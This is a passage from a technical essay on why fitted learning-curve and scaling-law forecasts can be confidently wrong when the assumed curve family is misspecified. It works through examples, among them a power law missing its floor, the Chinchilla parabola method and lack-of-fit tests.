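fitted noise variance = true noise variance + average squared misfit

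Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and the curve is one point too high at two anchors and one point too low at two others. The fitted variance is then about 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, for a standard deviation of 1.1 points. A 95% range based on this fitted value extends 2.2 points either side of the curve at every training size. It contains nearly all results at the anchors, so the forecast appears accurate when checked there. If the misfit grows to five points at a much larger size, almost every result there will fall outside the range, because the noise term includes only the average misfit at the anchors.

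A few bad points can affect the whole range in the same way. *What Can a Gaussian Process Design Test?* (De Boi and Van Soom, 2026) reports that shifting three of 40 measurements raised the fitted noise variance of a Gaussian process almost fourfold. The forecast includes this variance everywhere, even where the model fits well.

Misfit can also make the curve itself look too certain. The likelihood in Domhan's method and in LC-PFN's prior treats the noise in each measurement as independent, but a badly fitting curve tends to be too high or too low for many steps in a row. Real noise can also be correlated within a training run, since successive measurements test almost the same network. Sixty measurements may then contain only a few independent pieces of evidence, while the posterior narrows as if there were sixty. Swersky and colleagues point out that a Gaussian process can include correlated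 noise, and Adriaensen and colleagues list correlated noise among the features that future priors should have.

A forecaster who assumes that the fitted variance of 1.25 is all noise would conclude that a better formula would not help. Repeated runs at the anchors could correct this mistake by showing that the noise variance is only about 0.25.

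## Why certainty within a family does not make a forecast right

Quartile bands, confidence intervals and Bayesian forecasts all start from a curve family that someone has chosen. *Ambiguous Fits* notes that people who fit scaling laws typically consider only power laws. Their measurements may identify the best power law very precisely even if the true curve is not a power law. Statisticians call a family misspecified if it does not contain the true curve. A forecast from such a family can be both certain and wrong, for the following reasons:

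1. A range computed within a family reflects how much its plausible curves disagree, how much results scatter around them, or both.
2. More runs reduce the disagreement, and less noise reduces both.
3. Neither adds a curve to the family.
4. If the true curve is missing, the forecast settles on some other curve, and the range can shrink to nothing around a wrong value.

Mohr and van Rijn illustrate this with a case with no noise. Every run at an anchor then gives the same result, so the upper and lower ends of any range measured there are equal. The curves fitted to those ends are therefore identical, and the predicted range has zero width at every training size. But an inverse power law has only three parameters, and most sets of four points do not lie on any such curve. Despite what Mohr and van Rijn call "100% certainty", the fitted curve can miss even the points that the forecaster has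 already measured.

Some scientists work with data almost this clean. In *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime*, Swinburne and Perez (2024) study formulas that approximate slow simulations of atoms. Repeating a simulation gives nearly the same answer, but no choice of parameters makes the formula match every simulation. As data accumulate, the standard estimate of parameter uncertainty shrinks to zero, while the formula's error remains. In *Prediction-Centric Uncertainty Quantification via MMD*, Shen, Knoblauch and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem in biology, where standard Bayesian methods applied to a simplified model of cell signalling led to too much confidence in a drug treatment.

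### A power law without the floor

Suppose the true error at training size n is 0.10 + n^(−1/2), with a floor of 10%. A forecaster measures it without noise at nine training sizes, doubling from 100 to 25,600, then uses least squares on logarithmic axes to fit a power law that has no floor.

Let y be the natural logarithm of the error and x the number of doublings above 1,600, so that x runs from −4 to 4. The slope of the best line is the sum of x × y divided by the sum of x², which is −4.596/60, or −0.0766 per doubling. Dividing by the logarithm of 2 gives an exponent of about −0.11. The average of y is −2.015, so the fitted line is

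y = −2.015 − 0.0766 × x

One million examples is 9.29 doublings above 1,600. The line gives y = −2.727 there, and e^(−2.727) is 6.5%.

| Training size | True error | Fitted error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.0% | 18.1% |
| 1,600 | 12.5% | 13.3% |
| 25,600 | 10.6% | 9.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 10.1% | 6.5% |

The forecast for one million examples is about a third too low. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that an error in the floor can distort the exponent, and here the fitted exponent is −0.11, while the true excess error shrinks with an exponent of −0.5. At 25,600 examples the fitted curve is already below 10%, a level the true curve never reaches, and it keeps falling towards zero because it has no floor.

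The interquartile range does not show the problem. Without noise, the 25th percentile, the mean and the 75th percentile are the same at each anchor, so the three fitted curves coincide. All three give 6.5% at one million, so the range there has zero width.

A confidence interval calculated from the residuals is wider. The squared gaps between the logarithms of the measured and fitted errors add up to 0.0289. Dividing by 7 and taking the square root gives s = 0.064. The standard error at one million is 1.24 times this, or 0.080, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.4% to 7.9%. This interval also misses the true value of 10.1%, and so does the prediction interval, which runs from 5.1% to 8.3%.

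The measurements had no error. If the forecaster fits a power law with a floor to the same nine points, the fitted curve matches the true curve exactly and predicts 10.1%.

### What the range leaves out

The earlier split of a forecast's error into a part from the parameters and a part from the family left out noise. Let μ, f̂ and f\* again be the heights of the true curve, the fitted curve and the family's best curve, and let Y be the next result at the same training size. Then

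Y − f̂ = (Y − μ) + (f\* − f̂) + (μ − f\*)

The first bracket is noise. The second is the error from imperfect parameters, which averages zero over many repetitions of the experiment if the fit is a straight line. The third is a fixed gap. Squaring and averaging removes the products of different brackets, which leaves

average squared error = noise variance + parameter variance + (μ − f\*)²

Ranges computed within the family include only noise variance and parameter variance. Jiménez and colleagues derive a more general version of this result for machine-learning predictions and recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds. In more complicated fits, estimation bias adds to the fixed gap.

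Suppose the nine measurements in the example now have noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the error. The table gives the three parts at one million examples, calculated from logarithms, and the typical 95% confidence interval for a forecaster who knows the noise level.

| Runs at each size | Noise variance | Parameter variance | Squared gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.0155 | 0.188 | 5.1% to 8.4% |
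| 10 | 0.010 | 0.0015 | 0.188 | 6.1% to 7.1% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0002 | 0.188 | 6.4% to 6.7% |

The interval would contain the true value in about 6% of repetitions with one run at each size, and almost never with ten. It would still contain 6.5%, the value of the best power law, in 95% of repetitions, because the formula is correct for that target.

Less noise also makes the log score worse. For a bell-curve forecast, the penalty for a gap is the squared gap divided by twice the forecast's variance. If the forecast's standard deviation falls from 10% to 1%, the penalty for the gap at one million rises from about 9 to about 940, while the narrower curve's higher peak improves the score by only 2.3. Swinburne and Perez derive this inverse relationship between the penalty and the noise variance for their simulations.

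### Where the posterior concentrates

A Bayesian forecaster who uses a misspecified family becomes increasingly sure of the curve with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. If results really follow a distribution p and the forecaster uses q instead, the divergence is

KL(p, q) = average of [ln p(y) − ln q(y)] over results y drawn from p

This is the average log score lost by forecasting with q instead of p. If both are normal distributions with the same variance v, it equals the squared distance between their means divided by 2v. If the noise is equal at all anchors, the closest curve is therefore the one that a least-squares fit to unlimited data would give.

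Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the posterior eventually concentrates on a set of one or more parameter values. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates near the values with the smallest divergence.

An approximation in Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, shows how quickly this happens:

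posterior probability of θ ∝ prior probability of θ × e^(−n × [d(θ) − d\*])

Here n is the number of measurements, d(θ) is the divergence per measurement, and d\* is the smallest divergence of any curve in the family. A small disadvantage per measurement therefore becomes overwhelming as data accumulate.

Suppose the noise is again 10%, and a forecaster initially considers two power laws equally likely. Curve A is the best fit to the nine anchors. Curve B is the best fit to them among the power laws that give exactly the right value at one million.

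| | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 0.301 × n^(−0.1105) | 0.196 × n^(−0.048) |
| Forecast at 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 10.1% |
| Divergence, added over the nine anchors | 1.4 | 7.5 |
| Divergence at 1,000,000 | 9.4 | 0 |

One run at each anchor typically favours A by e^(7.5 − 1.4), or about 440 to 1, and two runs at each favour it by about 190,000 to 1. More data at these sizes make the forecaster more certain of the wrong forecast. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) contrasts this with a poor choice of prior probabilities, whose influence fades as data accumulate.

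A posterior interval may not have its stated coverage even for the curve in the family closest to the truth. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) gives a simple example in which a statistician estimates an average and wrongly assumes that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the real standard deviation is 2, the 95% posterior interval contains the true average only about 67% of the time. Coverage falls to about 16% if it is 10 and rises to almost 100% if it is 0.5. The centre of the interval is sound in all three cases, but its width is calculated from the wrong noise level.

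The same can happen to a learning-curve forecaster who takes the noise level from a different experiment. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, warn that coverage can be arbitrarily far below the stated level. Statisticians can correct the width with the sandwich covariance formula, which uses the scatter in the data. In the floor example, this would give a valid interval for the best power law, but that power law is still 3.6 percentage points below the true error at one million.

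### The best fit and the best forecast

Curve A is closest to the truth only over the measured sizes. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, define the divergence for a regression as an average over the inputs that occur in the data, so a different set of inputs can have a different closest curve. For a learning curve, the inputs are the anchors. The table shows the results of fitting the power law without a floor to different anchors from the same noise-free measurements.

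| Anchors in the fit | Exponent | Forecast at 51,200 | Forecast at 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,600 | −0.17 | 6.8% | 4.1% |
| 100 to 25,600 | −0.11 | 9.1% | 6.5% |
| 1,600 to 25,600 | −0.06 | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| 6,400 to 25,600 | −0.04 | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| True error | | 10.4% | 10.1% |

If the family contained the true curve and the measurements had no noise, any of these sets would give the same forecast. Mohr and van Rijn note more generally that the parameters that best fit the observed part of a curve are not necessarily the best for larger training sizes.

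The family that fits best may not be the one that predicts best, a distinction credited to Gu and colleagues. Suppose a second forecaster uses only flat lines. The best flat line through the nine anchors is at 13.3%. It typically misses the measured errors by about 21% of their value, compared with 6% for the power law. At one million, however, the flat line is 3.2 percentage points too high, while the power law is 3.6 points too low. The flat line forecasts slightly better here because the true curve has almost stopped falling, though flat lines are a poor choice in general.

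Studies of real curves rank formulas differently depending on the data and the test. Viering and Loog describe one study in which a formula fitted well in 86 cases. An exponential formula fitted best in 64 of them, and a power law with a floor in 13. In another study they review, the power law with a floor extrapolated best overall. These studies used different data, so the counts do not show that the exponential would have forecast worse on the same curves.

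*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) compares formulas by how well they predict the losses of language models with 2.4 billion weights, which the researchers left out of the fits. A simple power law did significantly worse than more complicated formulas. The comparison somewhat favours the complicated formulas, because the researchers also used the left-out losses to select each formula's parameters. Even so, it tests how well the formulas predict, which is what a forecaster needs to know. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly judges a scaling law by its predictions for new runs at the scale where someone will make a decision.

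### Do poor fits widen the range?

A forecaster can sometimes notice a bad family because poor fits produce wide intervals. In the floor example, the residual-based interval runs from 5.4% to 7.9% although there is no noise, so its width comes entirely from misfit. Mohr and van Rijn's claim that the range has zero width applies to ranges calculated from the scatter at each anchor, not to this one.

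The residual-based interval is too narrow for a forecast this far beyond the anchors. It uses the typical misfit at the anchors, which is about 6% of the error, while the misfit at one million is about 35%. The formula allows for extra uncertainty in the slope of the line, but not for the possibility that the true curve isn't a straight line. If the true curve followed a power law up to 25,600 and flattened only afterwards, the residuals would be zero and the interval would have no width.

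The residual-based interval also shrinks for the wrong reason, because its formula treats the residuals as independent noise that partly cancels as measurements are added. Suppose the forecaster trains ten times at each of the nine sizes and enters the results as 90 separate measurements. Without noise, the repeats at each size are identical to the first result and add no information about the curve, yet the 95% interval narrows to between 6.3% and 6.8%. Averaging the ten results at each size first would keep the interval at 5.4% to 7.9%, but adding new sizes between the existing ones would still narrow it.

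A more accurate noise estimate can make the interval a worse guide to the true error. Measuring noise from repeated runs at each anchor avoids counting misfit as noise. In this example, a forecaster who did so would correctly find no noise and calculate an interval of zero width, which would no longer reflect any of the misfit.

### Is a slightly wrong family good enough?

Another objection is that every formula is an approximation, and an approximate formula can still forecast well over short distances. In the example, the power law without a floor does so if the forecaster fits it to the last three anchors. At 51,200 examples, twice the largest anchor, it predicts an error of 10.3%, and the true error is 10.4%. Over a short enough distance, a smooth curve is almost straight on logarithmic axes, so a power law can follow it closely.

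Some forecasts of learning curves have been accurate. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fits a formula to the first 30% of training steps for language models learning to solve mathematical problems, and the fitted curves closely match the remaining steps. It also extends the formula from models with up to 32 billion weights to one with 72 billion, and the prediction is again close. This second test was not completely independent, because the researchers used the larger model's results to set two of the formula's parameters.

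Gelman and Shalizi similarly defend approximate models. They regard every model in social science as false, and ask only that a model resemble reality closely enough in the respects that matter for the conclusion. A fitted learning curve must therefore be accurate enough at the size relevant to the decision. The fit to the last three anchors predicts an error that is 0.1 percentage points too low at 51,200 but 1.0 point too low at one million. Being 1.0 point too low may be acceptable for choosing between two very different systems, but not for deciding whether the error will be below 9.5%.

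Fitting only the last few anchors reduces the misfit but increases the standard error, because a narrow range of data gives little information about the slope. With noise of 10% and one run at each size, the standard error at one million is about 12% of the forecast for the fit to all nine anchors, but about 45% for the fit to the last three.

A model can match the data closely and still be wrong elsewhere. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015) give the example of a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the true distribution. It can understate the chance of a result at least six standard deviations from the mean by a factor of about 14 million. They concede that this example is extreme, since even a moderate sample would reveal that the true distribution was not a bell curve. But smaller errors in the chances of rare results could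 be hard to detect, and would still matter to someone worried about those results. A learning-curve forecast at one million similarly concerns a region where the forecaster has no measurements.

Even a logarithm, which eventually predicts a negative error, may be useful near the anchors. But a range computed within the family does not show how far from the anchors the logarithm remains useful.

### Can a larger family solve the problem?

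A forecaster could instead choose a family flexible enough to contain the true curve. Mohr and van Rijn give Klein and colleagues' neural network as an example. In the floor example, one extra parameter is enough to include the true curve. With 10% noise and one run at each size, a power law with a floor gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7.9% to 13.0% at one million, which contains the true value of 10.1%. The interval is 5.1 points wide, compared with 3.2 for the power law without a floor.

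Allowing for a floor can widen the interval much more if the true curve has no floor. In the earlier example with a true curve of 2 × n^(−0.5) and noise of 5%, the forecaster assumed no floor and got a 95% interval of 0.173% to 0.232% at one million. If the forecaster allows for a floor, the same nine measurements give an interval of about −0.2% to 0.6%, which is more than 12 times as wide. The error can't be negative, but a floor of a few tenths of a percentage point is possible. It would be hard to see at 25,600 examples, where the error is 1.25%, and could more than double the error at one million.

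Extra flexibility also doesn't guarantee a different central forecast. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) proposes a family that includes ordinary power laws and curves that start near the level of random guessing. If all the measurements come from the part of the curve that follows a power law, fitting the larger family is equivalent to fitting the ordinary one, and the measurements give no sign of a later bend.

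Flexible models can still have estimation bias, which Jiménez and colleagues trace to limited data and to training methods that favour some solutions over others. The noise assumptions may also be wrong, even if the family contains the right curve. Grünwald and van Ommen tested this with data whose true average was zero everywhere. About half of the points lay exactly at zero and the rest were noisy, but the model assumed equal noise at every point. The family contained polynomials up to degree 50, including the correct flat line. With 100 points, the Bayesian forecast followed a wiggly curve and was inaccurate. When they made the noise equal, the standard Bayesian method worked well.

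Adding a "none of the above" option is not a simple solution either. Gelman and Shalizi point out that a Bayesian would need to say how likely the data are under that option, and that including it could change the results substantially. For a learning curve, the forecaster would also need to say what error the unknown curve predicts at one million. Jewson notes that even some very complex models may be misspecified.

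Suppose the family contains every curve along which the error never rises and the improvement per added example never increases. This family has no formula or parameters, and it includes the true curve in the floor example. The error falls from 10.88% to 10.62% between 12,800 and 25,600 examples. At 51,200 it can therefore be no higher than 10.6%, and no lower than the 10.1% it would reach if it kept falling at the same rate per example. This range is narrow and contains the true value of 10.4%.

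At one million, the same assumptions allow any error from 0% to 10.6%. More runs at the nine anchors cannot narrow this range, because the measurements are already exact. The forecaster would have to train on larger datasets or assume more about the shape of the curve.

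## Real curves outside the assumed family, and whether the data can show it

For any positive a and b, an inverse power law is monotone decreasing (it falls at every training size) and convex (each added example helps less than the one before). Exponential curves with a floor have the same two properties. If a true curve rises or steepens anywhere, all of these formulas are misspecified for it, and a forecaster can discover this without fitting any of them.

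### Curves that rise or steepen

Yan and colleagues looked for such curves in LCDB 1.1, for which they trained 28 learning algorithms on 265 datasets of tabular data, using about 600,000 hours of processor time. To decide whether a curve rises, they first average the error over the 25 splits at each anchor. They then find the largest increase from any anchor to any later one:

largest rise = max over i < j of [error at nⱼ − error at nᵢ]

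Noise alone makes almost every measured curve rise somewhere, so they use a paired t-test to check whether the average difference between the 25 results at one anchor and the 25 at the other is too large to be luck. Searching through many pairs makes a chance finding more likely, so they also apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of pairs. A curve with 50 anchors, from 16 to about 1,100 examples, has 1,225 pairs, so the p-value must be below about 0.00004.

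The convexity test takes three anchors at a time and checks whether the curve at the middle one lies above the straight line joining its values at the outer two. Fifty anchors give 19,600 triples, so the threshold is even stricter.

On 72 carefully selected datasets, 11.1% of the curves rose significantly, 10.3% were significantly non-convex, and 14.3% had at least one of these faults. This last share was almost the same on all 265 datasets. The previous version of the database has a quarter as many anchors, and the same tests find at least one fault in 8.1% of its curves. Its creators had concluded that the large majority of curves were well behaved.

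The share depends heavily on the algorithm. These figures are for all 265 datasets:

| Learning algorithm | Curves that rise or are non-convex |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.5% |
| Gradient boosting (many small trees added together) | 1.9% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| Ridge classifier | 17.0% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 24.9% |
| Multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network) | 27.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |
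| Support vector machine with a sigmoid kernel | 58.1% |

Rising curves are therefore a much smaller concern for a forecaster working with decision trees than for one working with discriminant analysis. In these runs, Yan and colleagues skipped the routine step of putting all input variables on a common scale. On the 72 selected datasets, scaling cut the perceptron's share from 29.2% to 6.9% but made no real difference to most of the other algorithms.

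The percentages are rough. The 25 splits of a dataset overlap, which makes a t-test too likely to find differences, while the Bonferroni correction makes it less likely to find them. Some of the curves may be non-convex only because they start with the early plateau that forecasters usually drop. Yan and colleagues used default settings for every algorithm and don't know whether tuning would remove the faults.

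A curve can pass both tests without being an inverse power law. The true curve in the earlier example with a missing floor is monotone and convex, yet the power law's prediction was off by more than three percentage points at one million examples. The share of curves outside any particular family could therefore be much higher than 14%.

To measure the effect on fitting, Yan and colleagues fitted several formulas, including a four-parameter power law, to every curve that was not almost flat. The typical mean squared error was more than ten times as large on curves that rise as on monotone ones, and the same was true of non-convex curves compared with convex ones. Since these errors are squared, the typical distance between the fitted curve and the measurements was a little over three times as large. They measured the errors at the anchors used in the fit, so the errors are evidence of poor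 fits but not direct evidence about forecasts.

### Double descent and dipping

Many of the rises have a known cause. In double descent, also called peaking, the error falls, climbs to a peak, and falls again as the training set grows. Loog and Viering, in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, trace it to instability that is greatest when the number of examples roughly equals the learning algorithm's capacity.

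The error of a linear classifier with one weight per input variable can rise to a peak and then fall as training examples are added. With fewer examples than variables, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and the algorithm can choose one with small weights. With equal numbers of examples and variables, there is typically only one perfect fit, which may need enormous weights to reproduce all the noise in the data. With many more examples than variables, no perfect fit exists and the noise largely averages out. In LCDB 1.1, the peaks for linear discriminant analysis occur where the number of training examples is close to the number of variables.

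Suppose a dataset has 500 variables and the forecaster has measured the error only up to 200 examples. The error may fall smoothly over that range even though it will peak at about 500 examples. The forecaster could anticipate this peak by counting the variables, but the capacity of a large neural network is harder to work out, and researchers have found curves with several peaks.

Some other bumps come from details of the training procedure. The perceptron in LCDB 1.1 was trained on small batches of examples, and at certain training set sizes the last batch contained only one or a few. This disrupted training and produced peaks at the same sizes on many datasets. These peaks are part of that procedure's true curve, since repeating the runs would reproduce them, but a different batch size would move them.

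In dipping, the error rises and never recovers, even with unlimited data. According to Loog and Viering, this requires a classifier that can't represent the best answer and a training procedure that minimises something other than the error being plotted. The second condition is common because error rates are hard to minimise directly. Yan and colleagues classify 7.1% of the curves on the selected datasets as dipping, but they could only check whether the error was still raised at the last anchor, so some of these curves might recover with more data.

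### A parabola fitted to perfect data

A wrong shape can also enter a forecast through a convenient approximation. Hoffmann and colleagues' second method for dividing a computing budget, in the Chinchilla study, has three steps:

1. For each of several budgets, train models of different sizes. A larger model must use less data to stay within the budget.
2. Plot the loss against the logarithm of model size, which gives a U-shaped curve. Fit a parabola and take its lowest point as the best size.
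3. Fit a power law to the best sizes and extend it to larger budgets.

Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, tested this method on losses calculated from the Chinchilla formula, E + A/N^α + B/D^β, with no noise added, so they knew the right answer. The method recovered it exactly when α and β were equal, but its forecasts were wrong when α and β differed.

The reason is that the U-shaped curve is not a parabola. Let w be the natural logarithm of the model size divided by the best size. With a fixed budget, the formula becomes

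loss = E + k × [e^(−αw)/α + e^(βw)/β]

where k depends on the budget. A parabola rises equally on both sides of its lowest point, but this curve does so only if α = β. With the published Chinchilla exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, the loss rises about 12% more for a model 16 times too small than for one 16 times too large. The fitted parabola compensates by shifting its lowest point towards larger models, which leaves too little data.

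The bias grows with the range of model sizes tried. With sizes from half to twice the best one, the forecast of the best amount of data was 0.3% too low. With sizes from one sixteenth to 16 times the best, it was 5.1% too low. For a formula whose exponents differ by a factor of three, the forecasts were 1.7% and 23% too low. Real experiments usually cover a range between these extremes.

The shift is the same at every budget, so it leaves the exponent of the power law in step 3 correct but multiplies all the best sizes by the same wrong factor. The best sizes therefore lie exactly on a straight line on logarithmic axes. A confidence interval based on their distances to the line would have zero width, even though the forecast would be up to 23% off. The misfit is visible only in step 2, where the parabolas do not fit the losses exactly.

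Czech and colleagues also ran simulations with noise, in which they tested the most unequal formula on ranges of model sizes that drifted away from the best size as the budget grew. This drift makes the exponent wrong too, and the error persisted even with 32 models per budget. Fitting the whole Chinchilla formula directly avoids the parabola and its bias, if the optimiser works properly.

Czech and colleagues also applied both methods to published results from Meta's Llama 3 language models. For a budget the size of the largest Llama 3 run, the parabola method's estimate of the best amount of data was about 60% higher than the direct fit's. If the direct fit is right, using the parabola estimate would waste 6.5% of the computing, worth about $1.4 million. Most of this gap probably came from where the runs were placed, because simulated Llama 3 data with milder placement errors gave a waste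 of only 0.2%. All these figures assume that the Chinchilla formula is true, which the paper lists as a limitation. If it isn't, the direct fit also has a family error.

### Comparing the misfit with the noise

A forecaster with real data doesn't know the true curve, but can use repeated runs to check the fitted one. NIST, the US standards institute, describes a lack-of-fit test that estimates the noise in two ways. One estimate uses the scatter among repeated runs at the same anchor, which doesn't depend on any formula. The other uses the distances from the average results to the fitted curve, which reflect both noise and any misfit. If the second estimate is clearly larger, the formula is probably wrong.

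Suppose there are m anchors, with rᵢ runs at anchor i and R runs in total, and the formula has p parameters. Let yᵢⱼ be the result of run j at anchor i, ȳᵢ the average there, and f̂ᵢ the height of the fitted curve. Then

misfit estimate = sum over i of rᵢ × (ȳᵢ − f̂ᵢ)² / (m − p)

noise estimate = sum over i and j of (yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ)² / (R − m)

F = misfit estimate / noise estimate

If the family contains the true curve and the noise variance is the same at every anchor, both estimates equal that variance on average, so F should be close to 1. If the noise is also normally distributed, statistical tables give the value that F would exceed by chance only 5% of the time.

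The test needs more anchors than the curve has parameters. A power law with a floor has three parameters, so the company with only three anchors can't test it, but a fourth anchor would make a test possible.

In the missing-floor example, the squared logarithmic gaps between the true curve and the best power law add up to 0.0289 over nine anchors, and noise of 10% has a variance of 0.01. With r runs at each anchor, the misfit estimate is on average 0.01 + r × 0.0289/7, which is about five times the noise variance when r is 10. The approximate chances of detecting the misfit at the 5% level are:

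| Runs at each anchor | Chance that the test rejects the power law |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 10 | 98% |

With two runs at each anchor, four out of five forecasters would detect no misfit, even though their forecasts at one million would typically be about a third too low. A nonsignificant result is therefore weak evidence for a formula unless the test had a good chance of detecting a misfit large enough to matter.

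A more specific test can do better. If the forecaster suspects that the curve is flattening, they can test for that by adding a squared term to the straight-line fit. This raises the chance of detection to a little over half with two runs and about 95% with five. Because the test looks for only one kind of departure, it could miss a bump or a sudden drop.

With enough runs, the test will reject almost any formula, including ones accurate enough for the decision at hand. It can also reject a correct formula if results at neighbouring anchors share noise. In LCDB 1.1, for example, each larger training set contains the smaller ones from the same split, so an unlucky early sample affects several anchors.

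Researchers usually can't run the test on large language models because they rarely train more than once at each size. All the real scaling data in *Ambiguous Fits* has only one run per size.

### Patterns in the residuals

The order of the residuals still carries information when each anchor has only one run. If the family is right, points above and below the curve should be mixed fairly randomly. A wrong shape tends to leave several neighbouring points on the same side. In the missing-floor example, the signs of measured minus fitted error, from the smallest anchor to the largest, are

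\+ + − − − − − + +

The measured errors are above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, as expected when fitting a straight line to a curve that flattens out.

One way to judge such a pattern is to count the unbroken stretches of the same sign. Here there are three. Four plus signs and five minus signs can be arranged in 126 ways, and 9 of those have three stretches or fewer, so chance alone would produce a pattern this orderly about 7% of the time. That is suggestive but not significant at the usual 5% level, even though these measurements contain no noise at all. (The calculation treats all orders as equally likely, which is only approximately true of residuals from a fit.)

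The count ignores how large the residuals are and which way the curve bends. In this example, the last two residuals are positive and grow from 3% to 8%. This is more worrying than a similar pattern at the smallest anchors, because the curve is already moving away from the formula as it approaches the range being forecast.

### Forecasting anchors already measured

Holding out the largest anchors imitates the real task more closely. The forecaster fits the formula to the smaller anchors, predicts the error at the larger ones, and compares the predictions with the measurements. Suppose someone fits the power law without a floor to the five anchors from 100 to 1,600 examples and holds out the one at 25,600. Without noise, the forecast there is 7.6% and the measured error is 10.6%, a gap that is hard to overlook.

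Noise makes it easier to overlook that a curve falls outside the assumed family. With one run at each anchor and noise of 10%, the 95% prediction interval around a typical forecast runs from 5.0% to 11.7%, which includes the measured 10.6%. With ten runs at each anchor, including the held-out anchor, the interval for the average narrows to between 6.7% and 8.7%, which excludes 10.6%, so the formula clearly fails.

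The distance of the held-out anchor matters just as much, because accuracy at twice the largest fitted size is little evidence of accuracy at 40 times that size. The same formula, fitted to the anchors at 3,200, 6,400 and 12,800, predicts 10.4% at 25,600, which is only 0.2 points too low. But the earlier fit to the last three anchors was a full point too low at one million.

The Marin team's Delphi models are a good example of a demanding test. The team used 81 smaller runs for fitting and held out 7 larger ones, the largest with nearly 300 times the computing of any run in the fit. Few forecasters can afford this, since a held-out run at the size of interest costs as much as the run they are trying to predict. Those who can afford only small held-out runs should at least avoid trying many formulas and reporting the one that did best on them, because it may have done best by luck.

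### Equally good fits with different forecasts

Even if a forecaster accepts the formula, the data may be consistent with more than one forecast. *Ambiguous Fits* keeps the formula fixed and searches for different parameter values that fit the data almost equally well.

In the main artificial example, ten losses came from a curve with a bend, falling with an exponent of 0.47 at first and 0.33 later, with 2% noise added. The researchers fitted a power law with a floor. To find every good fit, they divided the parameter space into boxes and calculated a lower bound on the fitting error of the curves in each box. They discarded boxes whose bound was too high and split the others into smaller ones. Unlike an ordinary optimiser, this procedure can guarantee that it has not missed a better fit.

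Two curves had fitting errors that differed by less than 0.12%. At 300 times the largest measured amount of computing, reaching the same loss takes 74.6 times as much computing on one curve as on the other. At that amount, all the fits within 1% of the best predict a loss between 0.120 and 0.239.

The curve that generated the data gives a loss of about 0.045 at that point, far below the whole range. The range includes every nearly optimal power law with a floor, but not the true curve, which has a bend and no floor. This reverses the missing-floor example, because here the fitted floor approximates the bend and makes the forecast flatten too early.

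In this case the data did contain evidence of misfit. The reported fitting error implies that the best curve misses the ten points by about 6% on average, three times the standard deviation of the noise. Someone with only one run per point might have mistaken this error for noise, but repeating the runs could have shown that it was too large to be noise.

The researchers also examined four real sets of language-model runs: Chinchilla, Llama 3, Delphi and a set from Apple. They fitted the Chinchilla formula in the standard way, starting an optimiser from 3,125 different points, and then searched for other parameter values that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest computing budget, the most extreme forecasts of the computing needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

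Part of this spread comes from poor optimisation. The standard fits had errors between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible, so many other curves could fit about as well. Finer grids of starting points generally narrowed the spread. The ranges are also not confidence intervals, since a cutoff such as 1% above the best fit has no fixed coverage. An ordinary 95% interval from ten points and three parameters would allow the sum of squares to rise by about 80%, and so include many more curves.

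Delphi is one of the four sets, and its own forecast was accurate at nearly the same distance. An accurate forecast therefore doesn't mean that the fitted data ruled out very different forecasts.

### When the curve goes flat

All these tests examine only the measured part of the curve. Suppose the error is 10% at 6,400, 12,800 and 25,600 examples, and further runs confirm each value precisely. The curve may have reached its floor, in which case more data would not reduce the error. Or it may be on a temporary plateau and fall to 4% by 400,000 examples. Mohr and van Rijn distinguish intermediate plateaus from the final one for this reason.

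No test on the existing anchors can separate the two cases. If both curves have the same heights and the same noise at every anchor, each possible set of measurements has the same probability under both, and so does each possible result of a calculation on those measurements. A flat line fits perfectly, its residuals have no pattern, and it predicts a held-out anchor at 25,600 almost exactly. More runs at the same sizes would only make the forecaster surer of the 10%.

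If we assume that a learning curve is convex, the benefit of each added example can never increase, so a curve that has gone flat must stay flat. But this conclusion rests entirely on the assumption, and about a tenth of the curves in LCDB 1.1 are not convex.

Yan and colleagues found late drops in perceptron curves on real datasets, where performance improved abruptly after little progress. They knew of no earlier examples on real data. They picked out the curves by eye, so they can't say how common such drops are. Rescaling the input variables removed them. Loog and Viering describe Gaussian process models whose curves have several plateaus. They also describe a proof that, for some standard learning methods and any chosen training size, one can construct a problem in which the error rises at that size. Such problems are artificial, but they show that a curve that has behaved well so far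 isn't guaranteed to keep doing so on every problem.

### Is there now a test for an unsuitable family?

A lack-of-fit test can rule out a curve family over the measured part of a learning curve, and it needs only an estimate of the remaining noise. Statisticians were using this test long before anyone extrapolated the learning curves of neural networks. Mohr and van Rijn were too pessimistic about the measured part, since they knew of no method that explicitly checked the curve family and saw no way to rule one out without almost exact measurements.

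Later work gives forecasters more ways to check the assumed family. Yan and colleagues' tests can reject every monotone and convex family at once without fitting any formula, but they would also accept many curves that are not power laws. Czech and colleagues can calculate the error from one particular approximation, but only by assuming that another formula is true. *Ambiguous Fits* searches over the parameters of a formula and doesn't test the formula itself.

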